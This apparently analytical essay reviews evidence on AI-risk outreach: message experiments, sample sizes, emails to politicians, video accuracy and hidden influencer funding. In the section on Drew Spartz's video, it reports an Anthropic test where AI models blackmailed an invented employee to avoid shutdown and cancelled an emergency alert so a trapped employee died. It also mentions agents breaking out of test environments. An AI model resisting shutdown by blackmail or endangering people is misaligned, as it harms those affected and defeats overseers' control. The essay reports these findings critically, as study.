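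The July script supported its warning about catastrophe by quoting Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found the quotes fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the Hugging Face story replaced them, and Engagious says the change had a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

Engagious gives no sample size or scores, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds. It replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, which participants liked better, and added an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction. News about AI could also have affected responses in the second round. The Hugging Face story may well be as effective as Engagious thinks, but a proper test would randomly assign people to see the same script with or without it.

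To get many strangers to act quickly, it is probably best to start with an everyday harm, since both the American ranking and the British trial support this. The evidence for this approach is much weaker if the aim is to make people understand or worry about losing control of AI. Meetings with British politicians suggest that a direct warning about extinction can work on people who agree to listen. Both sides most need an experiment that randomly varies which subject comes first and then measures support for policies against loss of control, but none of the experiments described here did this.

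### Whether concerns compete or reinforce each other

Some critics of AI companies argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that are already happening. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants saw five headlines with opening lines about existential risk, immediate harms or the benefits of AI, and a control group saw none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results.

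Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows the same headlines' effect on people's views of immediate harms. The p-value is the chance of a result at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values because they tested many hypotheses.

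| What people rated about immediate harms | Experiment | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether AI can cause them (1–5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Whether AI can cause them (1–5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Whether AI can cause them (1–10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How serious they would be (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| How serious they would be (1–10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |
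| How likely they are (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| How likely they are (1–10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Only one of the seven results supports the distraction argument. It narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Most of the other results point slightly the other way. In all the experiments, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

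This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not make people dismiss bias or job losses. But the experiments measured reactions straight after reading, and people can rate every harm highly, whereas newspapers have limited space on the front page and ministers have time for only a few bills. The result therefore counts against distraction in individual readers but leaves open whether extinction takes up the attention of funders, experts and regulators. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, makes this distinction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats most claims of distraction as false, which is more than these experiments can support.

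Campaigners who lead with jobs or children hope that concern about an everyday harm will carry over to loss of control, but they need evidence that it does. Hoes and Gilardi's article does not provide it, because they mainly studied how existential headlines affect views of immediate harms. Their experiments suggest that a campaign can mention both kinds of harm without losing people who care about only one.

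In Engagious's first round, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The policies included government tests of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies. If that holds for the wider public, a campaign could win support for the laws it wants without persuading people that AI might kill them. Conservatives were more willing to accept these specific measures than "more regulation" in general.

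Trippenbach and colleagues make a similar argument about the content of laws. Outrage over suicides that followed conversations with chatbots could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, which might also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They admit that it could instead produce only parental controls. The forum post cites the British teenager Molly Russell, whose death helped to bring about the Online Safety Act. That law also covered many harms besides the content Russell had seen, but they were still harms on online services. Moving from protecting a child from a chatbot to limiting how powerful an AI system may become is a bigger step.

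A simple experiment could test whether a message about children and chatbots also raises support for an emergency power to shut down AI systems. Researchers would show the message to one group but not another, then ask both groups whether they support that power and whether they support age limits on chatbots. If the message raised support only for age limits, campaigners could not count on concern about children to build support for the shutdown power.

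### A worked test of two messages

Suppose a campaign has two one-minute videos, one about chatbots harming children and one about people losing control of AI. It wants to know which does more to raise support for the emergency shutdown power. A different group watches each video, and a third group watches the beekeeping video. Everyone then chooses between the policy and the strongest objection to it.

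The campaign first decides how small a difference would matter. In an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans, messages about policies such as paying student athletes moved people's views by almost ten points on average, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*. Two competent videos about AI will probably differ from each other by less than that, so five points is a reasonable target. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

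> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the shares of viewers who support the policy after each video. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If support is 50% after one video and 55% after the other, each group needs about 1,560 people.

| Difference between the videos | People per group | Total with a control group |
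| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 points | 385 | 1,155 |
| 5 points | 1,560 | 4,680 |
| 3 points | 4,350 | 13,050 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 29,400 |

Halving the difference a test must detect roughly quadruples the number of people it needs, and many tests are too small to detect small differences. Social Change Lab's funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, planned about 1,600 participants across eight conditions. That is at most 200 people per condition, enough to detect a difference of about 14 points. If the final trial of 3,467 people also had eight conditions, it could detect a difference of about ten points. A registered Cornell trial, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, plans 250 people in each main group, which would be enough to detect a difference of 12 or 13 points on a yes-or-no question.

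Asking people for their opinion before they see the message can reduce the number of participants needed, because researchers can then allow for where each person started. If answers before and after have a correlation of 0.7, the sample can be about half the size. But some people will stick to their first answer to seem consistent.

Wilson paid $125.71 to survey 80 people from Prolific for about three minutes each, or $1.57 per person. At that price, surveying 4,680 people would cost about $7,350. If only 70% return for a follow-up a month later, the campaign must start with about 6,690 people to keep 1,560 in each group, and both rounds together would cost around $18,000. That is a lot for a small organization, but just over a tenth of the full cost of one AI in Context video.

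A test in an ordinary feed would be more realistic but would need far more people. If one in ten people offered a video watches it, and it raises support among those viewers by five points, average support among everyone offered it rises by only half a point. Detecting that takes about 157,000 people per group. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes a field experiment on this scale that Extinction Rebellion took part in. Researchers tested the group's advertisements for local climate events on more than 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities, comparing urgent appeals with polite invitations. They wanted to know which advertisements made people engage, which Facebook can record automatically. Measuring beliefs would mean surveying all those users, so a campaign will usually have to settle for a smaller test with paid participants.

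Suppose that the survey experiment finds 54% support after the video about children and 53% after the one about losing control. The margin of error on that one-point difference is about 3.5 points, so the children's video could be anywhere from 4.5 points better to 2.5 points worse. A five-point advantage for either video is therefore unlikely, though they may not be equally good. With only 100 people per group, the margin would be about 14 points, and the campaign would learn almost nothing from the same result. Wilson did not find a difference between four texts, but with only 25 readers per text, that result is similarly uninformative.

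The campaign should also check that people watched the videos and that support was not already too high to rise much. It can then use the control group to interpret the null result. If 48% of the control group, who watched the beekeeping video, support the policy, both AI videos seem to work, and the campaign can choose the one that is cheaper or keeps people watching longer. If 53% do, there is no sign that either AI video changed minds, and the campaign should rewrite both before it pays anyone to show them.

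## Whether these audiences go on to contribute

Someone can believe that AI is dangerous and never do anything about it. Most experiments on messages measure opinions within minutes of people seeing the message, so they can't show whether anyone later wrote to a politician or changed career. To find out, campaigners need to record what people did and estimate what they would have done without the message.

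Having no evidence of an effect calls for a different decision than having evidence that there was no effect. If nobody has counted how many viewers of a video gave money, the video may have raised nothing or a great deal, and someone should start counting. If a group emails 50,000 randomly chosen voters, leaves another 50,000 alone and sees the same turnout in both, the email did little and the group should spend its money elsewhere. Hardly anyone has measured whether AI risk outreach leads people to contribute, so there is little evidence either way.

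By December 2025 people had spent about 1.8 million hours watching the first two videos from the channel AI in Context, but Messinger wrote that the team had no good data on who was watching or whether it changed their behaviour. The team wanted viewers to act but wasn't sure how. A commenter from an animal charity evaluator asked what the team was evaluating for. The commenter added that animal advocates have made many documentaries without clear evidence that these are a cost-effective way to help animals. Messinger agreed, and called the lack of a final measure the team's biggest open question.

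### Careers in AI safety

Most of the evidence on careers comes from asking people who are already involved how they got there. According to 80,000 Hours, 59% of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey of people interested in effective altruism (EA) named it as important in getting them involved, more than named anything else. About 16% had first heard of EA there. Nearly one in five respondents reached the survey through 80,000 Hours, which biases the result in the charity's favour, but excluding them lowers the 59% only to 53%.

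Few respondents in these surveys mentioned video. In 2024, about 2% of men and 0.4% of women had first heard of effective altruism from a video other than a TED talk. *What's going on in video in AI Safety these days?* reports that only 17 people named a YouTube channel in 2020, and nine of them named one of two French channels, Science4All and Monsieur Phi. This doesn't show that video fails to recruit people, because both surveys came before AI in Context and asked about effective altruism, not AI risk.

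Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, has asked several hundred people in the field how they came to work in it. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that more than 60% named a particular fieldbuilding project, meaning one designed to bring people into the field, among the most important influences. Such projects can include courses and fellowships that last for months, so the result is weak evidence about whether a video in a social media feed leads people to contribute.

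For 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 people who run leading organisations suggested how applicants could build their skills. They named BlueDot's online AI safety courses most often, followed by the Talos Fellowship and MATS. A video can therefore help someone into a career by sending them to a course. Course sign-ups are also easier to count than new jobs because they happen sooner and more often.

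Among YouTubers, Robert Miles has the strongest reputation for bringing people into AI safety. Marcus Abramovitch informally polled roughly 50 people. All of them named Miles first, and three said his videos had brought them into the field.

But Abramovitch found nearly all of them in places where the AI safety field gathers. He was unlikely to meet viewers there who had gone into other work, so the poll doesn't measure what share of viewers change career. It also favours older channels. A student who saw one of Miles's early videos could have graduated and found a job by now, while AI in Context began only in July 2025.

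The three people are still evidence that long explainers can lead to careers in the field, and if a casual poll found three, there are probably more. But any of them might have come across AI risk another way a year or two later, in which case Miles gave the field an extra year or two of their work rather than a whole career.

80,000 Hours has better records of jobs. It knows of 142 people who found a job or other opportunity through its job board in 2024, and thinks the true number may be up to three times higher. Some of them would have seen the vacancy elsewhere. It applies a stricter test to its sourcing service, which suggests candidates to employers, by looking for hires where the employer was not already considering the person and the person had not applied. Between 2023 and mid-2025 the service ran 491 searches and learned of 24 hires that the search had at least partly caused. 80,000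 Hours does not report how any of these people first heard of AI risk, so readers cannot trace them to a video or an advertisement.

Individual stories provide some of the missing evidence. Singh turned down a six-figure consulting job and moved to the San Francisco Bay Area after coming across *AI 2027*, then co-founded the Frame Fellowship. Singh also reports that videos by Veronica Hylak, a Frame fellow, led a student to choose a thesis on preventing "AI psychosis" (delusions linked to chatbot use).

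*AI 2027* is a long text, though, and many of Miles's viewers first saw him on Computerphile. The known recruits therefore tend to be people who will read or watch something demanding. There is good evidence that outreach of some kind brings people into the field, and a little evidence that long videos do. There is no evidence either way for short clips and a low-engagement audience. The closest to a negative result is 80,000 Hours' finding that its advertisements attracted some promising users, but too few for the money spent.

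### Emails to politicians

On 30 May 2025 Siliconversations, then a little-known YouTube channel, released a video called *This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You*. The trick was to email a politician using ControlAI's online tool. Michaël Trazzi reports in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* that the video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views.

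Rational Animations also made a video with ControlAI that got 1.4 million views. After talking to people at both organisations, Trazzi believes it led to many fewer than 2,000 emails, though he gives no exact figure. If he is right, the rate was below 0.14% of views.

Trazzi thinks Siliconversations did better because it was "relentless" about the emails. The emails were the whole point of the video, rather than a link below a general explanation of AI risk. This is plausible, but the title may also have helped, because someone who clicks on a promise to stop AI from killing them is probably readier to act than someone who clicks on an animated film. A channel could separate the two explanations by giving several videos similar titles and varying how much time each spends on the request.

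The 2.5% may also overstate how many viewers wrote, because it counts emails and one person can send several. By January 2026, more than 30,000 people had used ControlAI's tools to send over 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers, or about five each. If Siliconversations' viewers also sent five each, about 400 people wrote, or 0.5% of views.

A large British experiment gives some idea of how likely these audiences are to act when asked. In July 2019 People's Vote, a campaign for a second Brexit referendum, emailed about 95,000 supporters whose MPs did not back one, asking them to write to those MPs. It randomly chose about 24,000 similar supporters to receive no email. *Mobilising support when the stakes are high*, by Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues, compares how many people in each group used the campaign's tool for writing to MPs.

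| Request | Audience | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Siliconversations video | At most 80,000 views | Over 2,000 emails, at least 2.5% of views |
| Rational Animations video | 1.4 million views | Reportedly many fewer emails, under 0.14% of views |
| Email from People's Vote | About 95,000 supporters | 3.4% of people wrote |
| No email from People's Vote | About 24,000 supporters | 0.1% of people wrote |

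The People's Vote supporters had already signed up to a campaign, and Brexit was the biggest political issue in the country. It would be remarkable if 2.5% of ordinary YouTube viewers had written about AI, so 0.5% seems more realistic.

Hardly any supporters in the experiment used the tool unless People's Vote emailed them. The researchers found no sign that the emails had merely drawn people away from WriteToThem, the most popular British site for contacting MPs. AI risk is much less familiar than Brexit was, so even fewer people would write about it unprompted. ControlAI's outreach therefore probably caused nearly all the messages sent through its tools. ControlAI now puts the total at over 195,000 but does not say how many came from each video.

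In the Brexit experiment, neither stressing urgency nor telling supporters that their MP disagreed with them made a difference on average. But past donors wrote more often when they knew that their MP disagreed.

### Whether the emails change votes

Messages from constituents can change how legislators vote. During a 2011 campaign for a Michigan law requiring schools to adopt anti-bullying policies, researchers randomly chose which state legislators would hear from voters about the bill. A consulting firm called constituents, described the bill and connected supporters directly to their legislators. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) reports that legislators assigned to receive calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill. The targets were 22, 33 or 65 calls per legislator, and the higher targets worked no better than the lowest.

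Emails from constituents may also influence legislators' votes. MSUToday (2023), Michigan State University's news site, describes research in New Hampshire in which such emails raised legislators' support for smoke-free workplaces by an estimated 20 points on critical votes.

Both bills were in state legislatures, whose members hear from few constituents about most issues. Bergan expects smaller effects on well-publicised, polarised subjects. Superintelligence was not such a subject in Britain before the summer of 2026, which is a reason for optimism about ControlAI's emails. However, British MPs already get a lot of email. In PoliticsHome's *I use artificial intelligence as an MP*, the member for Northampton South reports getting more than 500 emails a week, some from charities' template campaigns. ControlAI's 10,000 British emails would average about 15 per MP over more than a year.

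An email that takes 17 seconds to send is presumably mostly prewritten. The Congressional Management Foundation's *More Research Demonstrates the Ineffectiveness of Mass Email Campaigns to Congress* reports that identical emails are losing their influence, though the latest study it cites surveyed only junior staff. Personal contact seems to work better. The foundation's *Citizen Centric Advocacy* (2017) reports that 94% of congressional staff surveyed in 2015 said constituent visits would have at least some influence on an undecided lawmaker. These findings reflect staff opinions and don't measure effects on votes.

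Making a request easier therefore brings more messages but probably makes each one less persuasive. A campaign can compensate by asking everyone who sends an email to do something harder next. If one in 100 of ControlAI's 30,000 senders then met their representative, that would be 300 meetings. ControlAI invites people to join local chapters but does not report how many senders have joined.

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* estimates that emails alone won the campaign five to ten British supporters, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. The estimate has no control group, and it covers signatures on a statement, not votes. ControlAI gives no similar estimate for the United States, where most of its messages went.

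Direct lobbying may not work either. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four field experiments in two state legislatures in which lobbying had no detectable effect. This is a reason to check whether ControlAI's briefings change votes, but it is not evidence against letters from constituents, because the messages in the experiments came from lobbyists.

Outreach can clearly make people write to politicians, and such messages have changed votes on other subjects, but nobody has tested whether they change votes on AI risk.

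### Counting actions instead of minutes

The Siliconversations case led Trazzi to propose a different way of scoring videos. He would keep the quality scores from Abramovitch and Chen's QAVM but replace viewing time with action:

> Quality-adjusted views = views × audience quality × fidelity × alignment of message × successful calls to action per view

Multiplying views by actions per view gives the number of actions, which for Siliconversations is 80,000 × 0.025 = 2,000. The formula therefore counts actions, adjusted for quality, so a channel can't raise its score by buying views from people who do nothing. But it doesn't include the value of each action, so sending an email counts as much as starting a new career unless the evaluator adds a weight.

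A video that asks for nothing scores zero. That includes Trazzi's own daily clips, though he believes they prepare viewers for later material.

Trazzi acknowledges that the formula may be short-sighted, because a video can be the first step in a career change that takes years. Suppose a student sees a clip about AI risk at 17, watches Robert Miles at 18 and listens to a podcast at 20. At 22 she follows a link under an AI in Context video and joins a course. The formula gives all the credit to AI in Context, while a survey asking where she first heard of AI risk would give it all to the clip. Neither method shows whether she would still have joined without one of the four, which a funder needs to know.

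Some evidence suggests that people need repeated exposure. In the 2024 EA Survey, respondents who named anything that had helped them get involved named an average of 3.7 things. But the survey covers people who did get involved. Others may have seen just as many videos and articles and done nothing, so we can't tell from the survey how much each extra exposure helps.

Trazzi proposes comparing videos only with others that serve the same purpose, and looking for the step where the field loses the most people. He suggested that 80,000 Hours check whether its traffic rose after Miles linked to its careers advice, and that ControlAI publish the traffic from each of its collaborations. Neither appears to have done so.

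### Protests, donations and votes

After a year of making clips and videos, Trazzi organised a protest of more than 200 people outside the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. According to Singh, The New York Times and The Atlantic covered it, and the writer Scott Alexander, Nate Soares and Daniel Kokotajlo attended. All three were already prominent in debates about AI risk, so at least some of the protesters were not recruited through TikTok. Nobody seems to have asked the protesters whether they had seen Trazzi's videos.

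Some creators have got people to join groups. Communities started by Frame fellows gained more than 100 sign-ups in their first week. Trazzi also says an interview with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy led many people to sign up to PauseAI, though he gives no number. If sign-ups jumped just after it, the interview probably caused most of the increase. It is unknown how many of those people later came to a protest.

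No published data links donations to a particular video, article or advertisement about AI risk. Charities could easily collect this data by asking donors, when they pay, what brought them to the charity.

Nobody appears to have measured whether AI risk outreach changed votes in the 2026 American midterms. Any effect would have been hard to isolate because many voters will have seen advertisements about AI from several sides. By mid-July, super PACs focused on AI, which are political funds with no spending limit, had put $43.3 million into congressional races, according to WYSU (2026).

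Turnbull-Dugarte and colleagues cite 13 field experiments, run in American states, in which emails did not increase voter registration or turnout. So even a mailing list that prompts many letters to politicians may not get more people to vote.

### Passing the message on

Word of mouth is probably one of the most important results of outreach and one of the hardest to measure. In the 2024 EA Survey, 18% of respondents had first heard of effective altruism from someone they knew, more than from any other source. The share was higher among highly involved people (20%) than among the less involved (16%). Surveys of this kind understate the influence of mass media by an unknown amount, because someone who hears about AI risk from a sister who saw it on TikTok will report hearing about it from family.

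The ranking of sources also depends on whether researchers count only the first or main source or every source mentioned. *Empirical data on how teenagers hear about EA* covers 63 British teenagers who had taken part in programmes run by Leaf, an education group. The most common first or main sources were Leaf itself, another programme called Non-Trivial, and school. Among all the sources the teenagers mentioned, friends and Leaf were the most common. Friends may often reinforce an idea that someone first met elsewhere.

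The best available figures for AI risk are on sharing. Links from outside YouTube brought in 4% of the traffic to AI in Context's first video, but that figure excludes people who heard about it in conversation and searched for it. Viewers pass videos on, which brings in more viewers. It is unknown whether people who hear from a friend are more likely to act on AI risk.

### How to trace a contribution

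The simplest way to measure whether viewers contribute is to give each video its own link to the same petition or course. These links miss viewers who look the campaign up later and count people who would have signed anyway, so the total can be too low or too high. The campaign should also record people as well as messages, and check months later whether those people did anything else.

Questions on the sign-up form identify some of the people whom links miss. Three work best: where did you first hear about AI risk, what brought you here today, and what else influenced you? In its 2020 survey, Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy) asked people in several ways what had mattered in their path, and got several different measures of influence. The form should ask these questions at sign-up, because years later people will have forgotten most of the short videos they saw.

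Neither method shows what would have happened without the outreach. A campaign can estimate this by staggering its releases. Suppose a course normally gets 20 sign-ups a week and gets 90 in the week after a video. The video seems to have brought in 70, but some of those people may have signed up because AI was in the news that week. If the campaign has ten videos ready and picks their release weeks at random, it can compare weeks with and without a release, and the effect of the news should roughly even out. It also needs to leave gaps between releases, since people may keep finding a video for months.

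Mailing lists are easier to test because the sender decides who gets each message. ControlAI has around 50,000 British subscribers, or about 77 per constituency. It could ask them to write to a randomly chosen half of the roughly 600 MPs who had not signed its statement by May 2026. If 10% of the MPs in the other half signed, the test could detect a rise to about 18% among those who received letters. At the People's Vote response rate, though, one request would produce only two or three letters per MP, compared with a minimum target of 22 calls in Michigan. ControlAI would probably have to ask several times, or recruit more subscribers first, for a lack of extra signatures to be evidence that letters don't work.

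## Keeping the message accurate and the funding visible

A video can prompt thousands of letters to politicians and still mislead the people who write them. Its makers can also hide who paid for it, or alarm a viewer so much that they turn to violence. Critics accuse AI risk groups of all three, and the AI industry's campaigns face similar complaints about hidden funding.

### From "blackmail" to "murder"

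Drew Spartz's video about an Anthropic experiment flopped at first, with the word "blackmail" in its title. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Spartz told creators at an event in Berkeley that it reached 10 million views after he changed the word to "murder". He based the new title on a detail buried in Anthropic's paper.

Playing in the World Game's *AI's go rogue in the service of self-preservation* (2025) is the transcript of a video. Anthropic's researchers wrote a scenario in which an AI model read a company's emails and learned that an employee, Kyle Johnson, would shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. They tested 16 models. According to the video, Claude and Gemini threatened to expose the affair more than 95% of the time. In a more extreme scenario, an accident trapped an employee in a server room that was running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the emergency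 alert. Claude Opus and GPT-4.1 left the employee to die more than half the time, and three other models did so more than 90% of the time.

No real person was in danger, because the researchers had invented the employees and the server room. "Murder" is a defensible word for what the models did in that scenario, but someone who sees only the video's title will probably think an AI attacked a real person, and the opening is slow to correct this. According to the video's public source list, *Sources for No, Seriously, an AI Blackmailed a Researcher To Avoid Shutdown*, the narrator says at 16 seconds that an AI "literally tried to murder a company employee" and explains only at 39 seconds that this was an experiment. The list's title is also wrong about the victim, who was an invented employee, not a researcher.

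The narrator also says the researchers "didn't bias the models in any way". Nobody told the models to blackmail anyone, but the researchers chose to give them a motive and a means.

Some of the figures also need more explanation. Viewers hear that Claude Opus resorted to blackmail 96% of the time unless it was told not to. Almost ten minutes in, they hear that it did so 55% of the time when it believed the situation was real and 6.5% when it believed it was in a test. If these results came from the same trials, the overall rate could not exceed 55%. They presumably come from different versions of the experiment, but the narrator doesn't say so. The source list links each claim it covers to a source, but gives page numbers for only four.

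Creators can catch this kind of problem before release by showing the title and the first 30 seconds to a few people who don't know the story, then asking them what happened. If they say that an AI tried to kill someone and don't mention a test, the opening needs another sentence. Creators could also add "in a test" to the title, and YouTube's tools for comparing titles would show how many viewers that puts off. Campaigners depend less on invented scenarios than they did in 2025, because AI agents have since broken out of test environments and got into real systems.

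Distortion can also make a danger sound smaller. Hank Green left "extinction" out of the Center for AI Safety's statement but, as fromjason.xyz points out, still relied on the authority of the Nobel Prize winners who had signed it. Viewers heard them endorse something vaguer than the sentence about extinction they had signed.

### What the *AI 2027* video left out

One critic complained that AI in Context's video about *AI 2027* didn't tell viewers that the scenario depends heavily on its authors' intuitions, or that the design of their forecasting model may largely determine its results, whatever data they use. The scenario also relies on a graph of AI progress from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and several writers had criticized the methods behind that graph.

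The critic thought the video implied that most experts agreed with the scenario, and cited two surveys as evidence against this. In a 2025 survey, 76% of AI experts thought existing approaches were unlikely to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. In a late 2023 survey by AI Impacts, researchers' median dates for AGI were 20 to 90 years later than the scenario's.

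AI progress has since overtaken those forecasts. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that public models can now complete, half the time, tasks that take skilled humans up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Even people who expect a longer wait now give earlier dates than the survey did. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published by Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. The earliest median in the AI Impacts survey was around 2047. A video made today that presented the 2023 survey as current expert opinion would mislead viewers more than one that left it out.

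That does not settle whether the video was fair in July 2025. If viewers came away thinking that most experts agreed with its dates, they were wrong at the time. The title, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, contains no date, and some viewers complained that the video was too speculative, so they understood that it described a possible future. But they may not have known how the forecasters chose their dates, and nobody seems to have asked viewers about that. Of the people who rated the video on YouTube, 97.3% liked it, which shows only that they enjoyed it.

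The critic's point about intuitions has held up better than the surveys. Viewers should know that a forecast rests on judgement, even if it starts to look right. One sentence early in the video would be enough, such as "These dates are the authors' best guess, and many researchers expect it to take longer." Most viewers would miss a caveat near the end, because few watched that far.

### Attention before nuance

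Creators reply that a careful video doesn't inform anyone if nobody opens it. Spartz now prefers to tell stories about AI disaster because they evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". Jeffrey Ladish found that the field's technical terms meant nothing to strangers in bars and airports, but they wanted to hear more when he said "I think we might all die".

Avisha NessAiver's video about data centres and water got more than 800,000 likes on TikTok, while Transformer counted 452 likes for an influential essay by Andy Masley on the same subject. NessAiver then posted a second video that added more nuance. But TikTok decides who sees each video, so many people who watched the first will never have seen the second.

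A caveat that changes the meaning of a claim, such as "this was a simulation", therefore belongs next to the claim. A caveat that only adds precision, such as the exact result for each of 16 models, can go on a linked page for the few people who want it.

### Who paid for the post

A hidden payment is harder for viewers to notice than a false claim, because they can't look the payment up. In September 2026 the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder said she had turned down an offer to read out a finished script about AI destroying humanity. Nobody appears to have publicly established who was behind the offer. It would be unfair to blame a particular AI safety group on that evidence, since the apparent source of an offer may not be the real one.

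NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, showed how easily this can happen. In October 2026 it invented a consulting firm and emailed 60 political influencers, offering up to $2,000 for a one-minute TikTok video supporting a congressional candidate, on the condition that they not tell viewers about the payment. Political Wire's *Political Influencers Caught in Sting* (2026) quotes NewsGuard as saying that 21 were interested and did not object to this condition, while five declined. The headline of NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026) describes those 21 as the 35% who "agree" to post, which is a slight exaggeration. The test was not about AI, but it suggests that anyone willing to pay for secret promotion can find people to do it.

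The most detailed investigation of hidden payments in the AI debate concerns material that mostly favours the industry. In November 2026, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 accounts on X that had probably taken money to promote particular articles. Its reporter, Philip Dowdell, noticed that the accounts' links passed through the same tracking address, which he connected to Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays influencers for each click or other action.

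Dowdell found at least two dozen campaigns about AI. They most often attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or supported the Trump administration's position on AI chips and China. Only three of the promoted articles were cautious about AI or favoured safety. Someone may also have paid for the articles themselves, since one site filed four of the five it published under "Sponsored".

The tracking links are fairly strong evidence of payment but weaker evidence of who paid. Only one post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI, the industry-backed group. Urban Legend declined to comment. Model Republic also has a side in this debate. Its website links to the accounts of the Midas Project, which campaigns to hold AI companies accountable. But Model Republic has published its data, so others can check the pattern.

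Build American AI's own offer of $5,000 per TikTok video is better documented. *The Influence Machine*, a commentary on WIRED's reporting, says the marketing agency SM4 approached lifestyle influencers with left-leaning audiences in April 2026. The sample scripts were about China taking American jobs, and one ended with "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" Viewers would have seen what looked like a personal opinion, with no sign of who had paid for it. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* adds that the campaign encouraged influencers to mention data privacy and national security.

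Viewers cannot always tell who funded an advertisement from the name of the group that paid for it. Build American AI is linked to Leading the Future, whose backers include the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), American Mission, an arm of that network, spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for a Texas congressional candidate. The advertisement did not explicitly mention AI, so a viewer who noticed the group's name would have had no reason to connect it with the AI industry.

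Bensinger and Thompson (2026) report in *An Army of Paid Creators Is Carpeting the Web With Political Content* that campaigns in 2026 also paid ordinary people to call for tighter AI regulation. When Transformer asked people at the Plz Don't Kill Us creator programme whether they were manufacturing a grassroots movement, most shrugged. One fellow, Camden, agreed that it fits "the technical definition". Another, Wyn, argued that artists have always needed money to get started, and that they succeed because people connect with their work. This is a good defence of paying creators, but it doesn't justify failing to tell viewers about the payment.

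The investor Marc Andreessen called this world a "lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money", meaning money from undisclosed donors. Yet his own firm had just finished an eight-week programme for creators, and Model Republic links him to Build American AI, which it also calls a dark-money group.

The safety field's donors can have commercial interests too. Industry-backed political funds say the field promotes regulation that would favour Anthropic. Two of the field's most influential donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in the company, according to the Inquirer. Anthropic says all AI companies, including itself, need more scrutiny. The investments do not show that either donor influences what creators say, but someone who learns only the name of the charity behind a video won't know about the investments.

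The table asks the same questions of both sides.

| Case | Who paid | What viewers are told |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Future of Life Institute's creator grants | The institute | Recipients must disclose the grant |
| Plz Don't Kill Us | Partly the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | No disclosure rule reported |
| Script offered to Hossenfelder | Not publicly established | She refused, so there was no video |
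| Build American AI's lifestyle videos | Build American AI, through an agency | Nothing about the funding, according to *The Influence Machine* |
| Articles promoted through Urban Legend | Mostly unknown | Usually nothing; one post named Build American AI |

By this standard, the Future of Life Institute's grants do best and the two industry campaigns do worst. The record for the safety side may be incomplete, since Model Republic's investigation did not set out to examine that side.

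### What American law requires

The US Federal Trade Commission requires creators to disclose payment for commercial posts on social media but exempts political messages, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates* (2026). The Federal Election Commission, which oversees campaign finance, has never acted on proposals for its own rules. Four states require influencers to disclose paid political messages, but only in state and local races.

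An AI company that pays someone to recommend its chatbot has to make sure viewers know about the payment, but a group on either side that pays for a video about AI laws probably does not. A video that promotes both a law and a book is harder to classify, so its sponsor should ask a lawyer before releasing it. In June 2026 Mark Takano, a Democratic congressman, introduced a bill to require disclosure from anyone paid by a candidate or political committee. The bill might still leave out many AI campaigns, because much of their money comes from nonprofits.

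TikTok's rules are stricter than the law: they ban paid political posts, including those by creators, which can make disclosure harder. Katie Porter's campaign for governor of California paid the influencer Sander Jennings $22,000. He said they had agreed to disclose the payment in the comments to get around TikTok's practice of removing such posts. Several of the campaign's disclosures ended up in a section for potentially offensive comments, where viewers had to click to find them. A group that pays for TikTok videos in favour of AI regulation could face the same problem, and it should publish elsewhere if TikTok would remove a video for disclosing the payment.

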